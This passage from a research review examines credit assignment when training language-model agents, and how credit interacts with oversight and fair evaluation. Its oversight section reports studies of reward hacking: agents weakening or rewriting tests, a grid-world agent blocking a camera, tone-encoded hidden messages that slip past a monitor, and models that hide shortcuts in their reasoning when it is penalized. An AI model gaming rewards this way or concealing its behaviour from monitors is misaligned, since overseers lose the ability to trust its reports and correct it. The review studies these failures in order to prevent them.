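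Someone still has to choose the maximum length of the sequences to compare. Text-answer success was 34.7% with a limit of one command, 29.8% with two, 44.5% with three, 41.1% with four and 36.2% with five. Only the limits of three and four beat the 39.0% achieved without command-level credit. Su and Wen also acknowledge that similar commands can have very different effects. For example, a command that deletes the right file may look much like one that deletes the wrong file.

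### How much detail should a stored skill contain?

A similar question arises for stored skills, which can describe a procedure in one line or in six numbered steps. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, rewrote SkillRL's ALFWorld library in a shorter and a longer form, keeping the same principles, and gave each version to seven models:

| Model | No skills | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
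|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 16.4% | 20.0% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 27.9% | 25.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 36.8% | 42.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 40.7% | 41.4% | 42.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.7% | 12.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 7.9% | 15.7% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.4% | 36.4% | 35.0% | 44.3% |

Detailed skills hurt the three smallest models that received them and helped the larger ones, but a model's size doesn't predict which version of the skills works best for it. The two 4-billion-parameter models did best with different versions, and Qwen3-8B did best with no skills. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often solved tasks by short, direct routes, and that the skills made it explore and deliberate more than necessary. Differences of a few points mean little with 140 tasks. The success rates by task type also imply that the mix of tasks given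 to the Qwen3 models was slightly different in the concise and detailed conditions than in the other two.

This experiment studied instructions without changing the models' parameters, so it did not assign reward to any token, step or skill. A model that reads instructions best in small steps might still learn best from credit for whole skills.

The result bears indirectly on credit, because it affects what to blame when a stored skill fails. The same skill can help one model and hinder another, so a failure may come from a poor match between the skill and the model. When Yu and colleagues rewrote the skills separately for each model, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose to 57.9%. An agent also changes during training, so a skill that suits it at the start may need rewriting later.

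## Do step rewards make an agent easier to oversee?

A final reward depends only on the result, so it can reinforce cheating. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. It earns the same reward for rewriting the tests so that they can't fail as for fixing the bug. Process supervision, which scores each step on its own merits, might restrict the agent to methods an overseer approves of. The overseer is whatever supplies the scores, such as a person, a written rule or another model.

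Whether step rewards make an agent easier to oversee depends on how training uses the scores. Most methods also pass later rewards back to earlier steps, so a step that sets up a successful cheat still gets credit.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One 70-billion-parameter model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Another generated its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. Annotators then looked for mistakes in solutions with correct final answers.

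| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, selected by final answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two models got about as many answers right, but the one trained on outcomes more often reached them through faulty reasoning. In one solution, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still got the correct number of face masks. The size of the gap is uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough.

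Uesato and colleagues also reduced faulty reasoning without training on labels for individual steps. They used final-answer labels to train a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. When they picked the best of 96 solutions, training the solver on this model's scores instead of directly on final answers cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%.

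They caution that mathematics may be a favourable case, since a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant might raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more feedback, about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder problems. They used a reward model trained on these labels to pick the best of many candidate solutions, and the selected solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this method was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

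Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is also safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. But they did not use the reward model's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiments show that step labels produce a better reward model, but do not test how a model would behave after thousands of updates meant to raise its scores.

### Training one step at a time

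Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address cheating that takes several steps. MONA, developed at Google DeepMind, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Leaving out discounting, the two kinds of training credit step t with

ordinary training: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rₜ + approvalₜ

where T is the last step. The approval is the overseer's own estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see in advance. What actually happens later doesn't affect the credit.

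In one experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was mainly the share of these tests that the program passed. The agent could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial.

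These invented numbers show the incentive. As in the experiment, the reward for the tests is weighted one-tenth as heavily as the reward for the program.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Expected reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary credit for writing the tests | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| MONA's credit for writing the tests | 0.09 | 0.09 |

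MONA doesn't favour thorough tests here. It only removes the benefit of weakening them.

Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Ordinary training taught the agent to write simple tests, so it earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

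A second experiment involved hidden messages. The agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time.

With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant, whom it was supposed to accept, it described an income barely above expenses as a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality,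 and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

### Most step-level credit keeps the incentive

Both methods in these experiments rewarded the agent at every step, so step rewards alone didn't prevent the cheating. The cheating depended on whether the reward for the second step could reinforce the first step.

Most methods that assign credit by step can still reward an agent for cheating, because they derive that credit from the outcome. In a survey of these methods, Zhang defines the core ones as those that change how an "outcome-derived learning signal" is divided among actions. Under GiGPO, for example, if one agent edits the tests and succeeds where others starting from the same state fail, the edit gets positive credit.

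More accurate credit could make cheating easier to learn. If a run earns its reward because one step disabled a check, precise credit reinforces that step sooner.

Basing approval on trial continuations doesn't solve the problem either. On the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, and the frozen model picked up the signal. The same problem could affect methods such as RTPO and AgentPRM, which estimate a step's value from the outcomes of sampled runs. Even an accurate estimate will be high for a step that enables cheating if the cheating succeeds.

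A few of the rewards described earlier meet MONA's condition. SkillGate's credit for choosing a skill doesn't depend on whether the task succeeds, and *Klear-AgentForge* treats each tool call as a separate problem. But both also train on final rewards, which can reinforce cheating elsewhere in the run.

### What the overseer's foresight costs

Agents trained with MONA don't learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a blunder. An overseer who thought the same would have discouraged the move. Agents trained with MONA will therefore generally get less reward than agents trained in the ordinary way, although part of the difference may be reward that the ordinary agents get by cheating.

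The loss depends on how good the approval is. MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals each step's true future value under that policy, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the true future value under the expert's policy. Real overseers' approval is less accurate than either result requires.

Farquhar and colleagues studied this trade-off in a small grid world. The agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected the box going in. The agent could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with another box. When approval was accurate, agents trained to optimise only one step ahead behaved as intended, while those trained over longer horizons cheated. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

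MONA also can't prevent a cheat that fits within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could have written a program that recognized each test and returned the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This adds another consideration to choosing a unit of credit, since a whole skill may be a natural unit for learning but too long for an overseer to check.

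Both experiments with language models had only two steps, and the longer runs took place in the grid world. A 50-step run would need 50 judgements, each made without seeing how the run turned out. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would first improve the detection of cheating.

### Padding the score

Step rewards also give the agent more opportunities to earn reward without doing the task. Zhao and colleagues gave this as one reason for using a plain final reward in MUA-RL. When training adds up the step scores, the agent can gain by taking more steps. Potential-based shaping avoids this, but the scores from a process reward model usually don't have that form.

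PURE, a training method from 2025, replaces the sum of future step scores with their minimum. Suppose a process reward model scores two solutions to a maths problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, then padded | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1 |

The padding might consist of true but pointless remarks, such as restating the question. Four such remarks more than offset the mistake if the step rewards are summed, but no number of them can if the score is the lowest step reward.

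Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions by the product of their step scores, which also puts the correct solution first (0.65 against 0.06). But a product penalizes longer solutions even when the extra steps are useful. Adding three sound steps, each scored 0.9, would lower the correct solution's product to 0.47, while its lowest step score would stay at 0.8.

Using the minimum also has a loophole, because an answer that only restates the question and scores 0.9 beats the correct solution. The scores therefore have to measure progress as well as correctness, or training has to keep the final reward. Lightman and colleagues met a version of this problem while collecting their labels. At first, they extended each solution with a step that labellers had approved, or with a merely acceptable one if there was nothing better. Many solutions got stuck in long series of reasonable steps that made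 little progress.

One-step training doesn't remove this loophole. If a harmless remark earns more approval than a useful but risky action, MONA's agent will learn to make the remark.

### Penalizing what the model writes

In a maths problem, the written reasoning is the work, so scoring the reasoning also scores the action. An agent's reasoning is separate from the commands it sends to the environment, so the agent can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by changing what it writes while still sending the same commands.

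In October 2026, Google reported such a case, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

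If the 26% accurately reflects the increase in shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it acknowledged fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had dropped by more than half. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

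A simple calculation shows why a larger penalty might not help. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly 60% of the time, while a shortcut always passes the final check:

| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 for mentioning the shortcut | Penalty of 0.5 for taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

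The unmentioned shortcut remains the best choice no matter how large the penalty in the middle column is. The penalty in the last column makes honesty the best choice if the overseer can always recognize a shortcut from the agent's actions. If the overseer catches only half of the shortcuts, a shortcut earns 0.75 on average, which is again more than honesty earns.

Ease of oversight depends more on what the overseer reads when scoring than on which tokens receive the credit. GRPO applies a run's advantage to both the reasoning and the commands, so a penalty for an action also changes the reasoning that led to it. But if the score depends only on the action, an agent that takes a shortcut receives the same penalty whether or not it mentions the shortcut, so it gains nothing by hiding it.

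Overseers who ignore a model's reasoning lose useful evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch far more cheating than one that sees only its actions and outputs. In that study, the weaker model GPT-4o could effectively monitor the stronger o3-mini. Adding such a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when the optimization was light. Other results are mixed, according to *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, and training against written reasoning doesn't always make it less informative. In MONA's loan experiment, hidden messages emerged even without the monitor's penalty. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the penalty's sign by mistake, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone.

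One compromise is to read the reasoning to detect cheating but keep it out of the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic repeatedly failed to keep it out by accident, and warns that later models could partly inherit the disguised reasoning if they learn from the affected ones. Even if the reasoning is kept out of the reward, it may not stay informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that improvements in pretraining help models solve problems without writing any. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

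## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

Researchers have mostly judged these methods by how often the trained agent succeeds, without checking whether the credit was correct. But an agent can succeed more often for other reasons. A different prompt explained about half of HiPER's lead, and Modecrua and colleagues attributed most of the gap between their final and step rewards to a higher learning rate. Correct credit therefore needs a definition separate from the success rate.

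### What correct credit would mean

Zhang defines an action's credit as the difference in outcome when another action replaces it and everything else follows a declared protocol:

credit = E[R | z, do a] − E[R | z, do a′]

Here z is the complete state just before the action, a is the action the agent took, a′ is its replacement and R is the final reward. "Do" means the experimenter forces the action instead of waiting for runs in which the agent chooses it. The protocol specifies who continues the run, for how long, how the result is scored and whether the two continuations share random events.

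How much credit an action gets depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an agent at the dining table, holding a cup, succeeds 70% of the time if it walks to the sink and 5% of the time if it tries to clean the cup on the spot. Walking has a credit of +0.65 compared with cleaning at the table, but only +0.10 (its advantage) compared with the agent's usual success rate of 60%.

Zhang first shows that restoring the exact state and running both actions gives an unbiased estimate of this difference, though the estimate can still be very noisy. Measuring a gap between success rates of 70% and 60% with a standard error of 5 points takes about 180 pairs of independent continuations. If both continuations in each pair use the same random numbers, and the better action succeeds whenever the worse one does, 36 pairs are enough. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies this old simulation technique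 to credit assignment for language models. The technique saves fewer runs as the two continuations diverge and the same random numbers begin to affect different events.

The second result is that text records alone may not be enough to determine even the sign of the credit. Suppose the environment flips a coin before the agent acts and never shows the result. After heads, command A succeeds and B fails, and after tails the reverse happens. Choosing A over B has a credit of +1 after heads and −1 after tails, but the transcript up to that point is identical. More transcripts don't help, because A and B each succeed half the time, just as they would if the coin alone decided success and the command made no difference. Restoring the environment's state does help, because the coin keeps the same result.

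For training, this kind of ignorance does little harm. The agent can't see the coin either, so the average over heads and tails is all it can act on. The average itself goes wrong when the agent's choice depended on something missing from the record. Suppose the agent did see the coin, in text that the software later cut from the history, and chose A 90% of the time after heads but only 10% of the time after tails:

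| Command | Success after heads | Success after tails | Success in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 73% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 27% |

B is 10 points better in both cases but looks 46 points worse, because the agent mostly chose it when the task was hard.

Zhang sorts evidence about credit into four tiers: real reruns from a restored state, comparisons of logged runs under explicit assumptions, a model's estimate of what would have happened, and scores that only predict success. RTPO, which restores the environment at every step, is designed to provide first-tier evidence. GiGPO's comparisons between matching states belong in the second tier at best, and HCAPO's hindsight scores belong in the third. Scores in any tier can still be useful for training.

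### Replaying a step

Restoring an earlier point in an agent's run requires a saved copy of any external environment as well as the transcript, because feeding the transcript back to a model doesn't recreate the files, bookings or web pages that the agent had changed. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) studies teams of language-model agents whose whole state is the text, so replaying the text is enough for them.

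Even the model may not return to exactly the same state. As it writes, it stores intermediate results for the text so far. Feeding the text back in makes it recompute them, and small rounding differences can lead to different words. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on school maths problems. At tokens where the model had nearly chosen another word, he sampled continuations from both words and compared their success rates.

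He did this twice from the stored results and once from re-fed text. In the main test, the two identical passes disagreed on whether the credit was positive, zero or negative for 15.1% of the tokens with at least one non-zero estimate. Re-feeding raised this to 33.8%. Most of the changes were to or from zero, and the errors averaged out to about zero, so they have little effect on a method that averages over many tokens. They have more effect on a method that picks out the most important tokens, because the sets chosen from stored results and from re-fed text overlapped by 68%, compared with 84% for the two identical passes. All the differences disappeared with software that makes the rounding independent of how requests are batched.

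Haiyue Zhang (2026) ran a similar check in ALFWorld in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, restoring the state before each of 172 steps. From each state, a 7-billion-parameter agent repeated the original action and tried four alternatives, with 16 continuations per action. A second, independent set of continuations brought the total to 27,520.

The credits from the two sets had a correlation of 0.74, but their rankings of the steps had a correlation of only 0.33. A few steps with large effects can produce the higher correlation even when the order of the other steps is mostly noise. In the second set, the credit was clearly different from zero at only 3 of the 172 steps. With sixteen continuations, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and many published methods use far fewer continuations.

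The same study tested whether a credit score finds good places to change a failed run. In each of 30 failed runs, it used a score adapted from HCAPO to pick one of four steps, then used a first set of continuations to pick the best alternative action at that step. In a second set of continuations, this alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original action. But it did only 3.3 points better than the same procedure at randomly chosen steps, with an interval from −2.1 to +13.3, so most of the benefit may have come from trying several alternatives, regardless of the step. In 23 of the 30 runs, the score also led to the same step as the much simpler rule of picking the step where the agent was least confident.

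HCAPO's training gains may be real even if it ranks steps badly. Adding the same amount to the credit of every action in a situation doesn't change the average update, but it can change how steps from different situations rank against each other.

### What the papers report

Zhang's survey also includes an audit of reporting. Up to 31 July 2026, it covers 69 papers, and the audit uses the full text of 42 of them:

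| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that gives the whole run one credit | 40 |
| A test that changes only the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for the methods compared | 19, and 21 more in part |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| Any clear evidence of uncertainty, including repeated training | 19 |
| The extra cost of the credit method, as a number | 21, and 2 more by a proxy |

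Nearly all the papers test their method with and without its main component, but fewer than half fully match the budgets of the methods they compare. Half report no uncertainty. Papers on agents repeated training more often (9 of 27) than papers on reasoning (1 of 15). Zhang removed the survey's earlier compilation of reported gains because the models, data and budgets differed too much for a ranking.

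This is a single structured survey, not a systematic review. Its search may have missed papers, and the 42 papers it covers are not a random sample. A paper that does not report its costs may still describe a good method.

### Small models in small worlds

Most methods for step-level and skill-level credit have their main results on ALFWorld and WebShop, with models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. The best methods already score about 97% on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model, which leaves little room for improvement. On the 134 test tasks in new rooms, that score means four failures, and one more success adds 0.7 percentage points.

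The small number of training runs is a more serious limit. STAC, the method that penalizes agents for switching subgoals too soon, beat HiPER by 8.1 points on ALFWorld, with three training runs for each method. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.2 to 16.0 points for that gain and describe inferences from three runs as low-powered. The standard deviation of success between runs in their experiments was about 3.5 points. Many of the gains over GiGPO are about 3 points, and with that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require more than twenty runs per method.

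Scores also depend on when training stops. With Llama-3.2-1B on ALFWorld, STAC scored 52.1% at its best checkpoint and 40.4% at the end, while HiPER fell from 28.6% to 17.2%. The gap hardly changed, but comparing one method's best score with the other's final score would favour the first. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score also tends to inflate the reported result, because the chosen checkpoint may have scored well partly by luck. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 90% and each faced 128 independent test episodes, the highest score would be about 4 points too high on average.

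The HCAPO paper takes competing methods' scores from earlier papers, which adds another source of error because the same method's score can differ by several points between papers. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining the competing methods, but the comparison then depends on how carefully they tuned those methods.

### A test on long software tasks

One study goes well beyond household tasks. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs in runs of up to 200 steps. They compared their own method, also called SWE-MILE, with GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO, and with SWE-TRACE, in which a language model scores each run against a list of criteria.

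SWE-MILE rewards progress during the run. Whenever the agent changes the code, a copy of the environment runs the project's tests in the background. The progress score is

p − 0.1 · (any test broken) − 0.5 · b

where p is the share of the failing tests that now pass, b is the share of previously passing tests that now fail, and the bracket is 1 or 0. If the agent fixes two of four failing tests but breaks one of 100 working ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.395. Each step receives a fifth of the change in this score, plus a smaller reward for finding relevant files and a share of the progress made in later steps. Training adds this to the usual credit for the final result. As with potential-based shaping, the agent can't profit from breaking a test and then repairing it.

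The table shows average success over four attempts per task:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% |
| GiGPO | 58.4% | 34.7% |
| GraphGPO | 59.9% | 35.1% |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% |

In Cui and colleagues' coding experiments, GiGPO beats GRPO by only 0.2 and 0.8 points, compared with more than ten points in Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments. GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state, but two agents' code almost never matches exactly, so Cui and colleagues treated states as equal if the same numbers of tests passed and the agents had seen the same relevant files. GiGPO's agent still took fewer steps than GRPO's on SWE-bench Verified, averaging about 94 instead of 114.

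SWE-MILE's lead is larger, and removing its progress rewards cut success on SWE-bench Verified to 59.4%. But SWE-MILE also used test results from the middle of the run and a list of the files that matter for the correct fix, while GRPO used only the run's final success or failure. SWE-MILE also gives some credit to a failed run that fixed half the tests. The experiment therefore shows that information about progress helps, but not how much of the gain comes from crediting the right steps. Cui and colleagues reimplemented the rival methods, chose the best checkpoint for each, and report no repeated training runs.

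They also trained a 35-billion-parameter model, with about 3 billion parameters active per token, to write whole software projects in up to 500 steps. On NL2Repo-Bench, it scored 25.7 before training, 28.0 with GRPO, 30.1 with GraphGPO and 33.1 with SWE-MILE. Frontier models remain far ahead of the agents in these experiments. Cui and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A credit method that helps a 9-billion-parameter model might add little to a model that rarely fails.

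### A fair test

The hardest part of a fair comparison is to change the credit and nothing else. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, did this by training every version of an agent on the same batch of runs, for a single update, with the same limit on the size of the update. The agent was a 14-billion-parameter model doing retail customer service. The scores below measure partial success on new tasks, averaged over five repetitions (four for the random steps):

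| Credit | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Final reward of 0 or 1 | 0.484 |
| Final reward with partial marks, equal credit for every step | 0.563 |
| The same total credit, moved to steps that made measurable progress | 0.510 |
| The same total credit, moved to random steps | 0.513 |

Moving the credit to the steps that made progress was worse than spreading it evenly. Crediting random steps did about as well as crediting the steps that made progress (last row), so the problem seems to have been concentrating the credit, whichever steps received it. In 98% of runs, all the measurable progress came from one step, the final change to the database. The agent needed five to eight tool calls to succeed, but the calls that looked up a customer or an order didn't change the database, so they received no credit.

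The uncertainty range for the difference between the last two rows is −0.07 to +0.10, so choosing the right steps could still matter. The result also doesn't carry over directly to methods such as GiGPO, which add step-level credit to the credit for the whole run instead of moving all the credit to one step. Still, a control with random steps is easy to run, and few papers include one. GACA's test with shuffled weights was a control of this kind.

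Training on shared runs isolates the effect of the credit method only for the first update, because afterwards each agent generates its own runs. A fair test therefore needs a second stage that trains an agent with each method to the end, starting from the same model and prompt and with equal tuning effort. The budget should count everything a method uses, including extra continuations, calls to a judge model and test runs in the background. If a method needs four times as many environment steps as GRPO, GRPO should get four times as many runs per task. More runs can help a great deal by themselves, as CANOPY's experiments with groups of 8 and 32 suggest. According to Zhang, no paper has systematically compared these two ways of using the same compute.

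The methods should also have access to the same information. If one method uses test results during the run, the GRPO agent should at least receive partial reward for the tests that pass at the end. Researchers should fix the checkpoint in advance or choose it on separate tasks, and repeat training enough times to detect the difference they care about. With large models, they may have to look only for large differences.

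Researchers could check the credit itself by restoring the environment at a sample of steps and comparing the method's scores with the results of real continuations. A second, independent set of continuations would show how closely any score could be expected to match those results. The tasks should also include some where the untrained model fails often and different runs rarely reach the same state, because GiGPO's advantage over GRPO nearly disappeared under those conditions.
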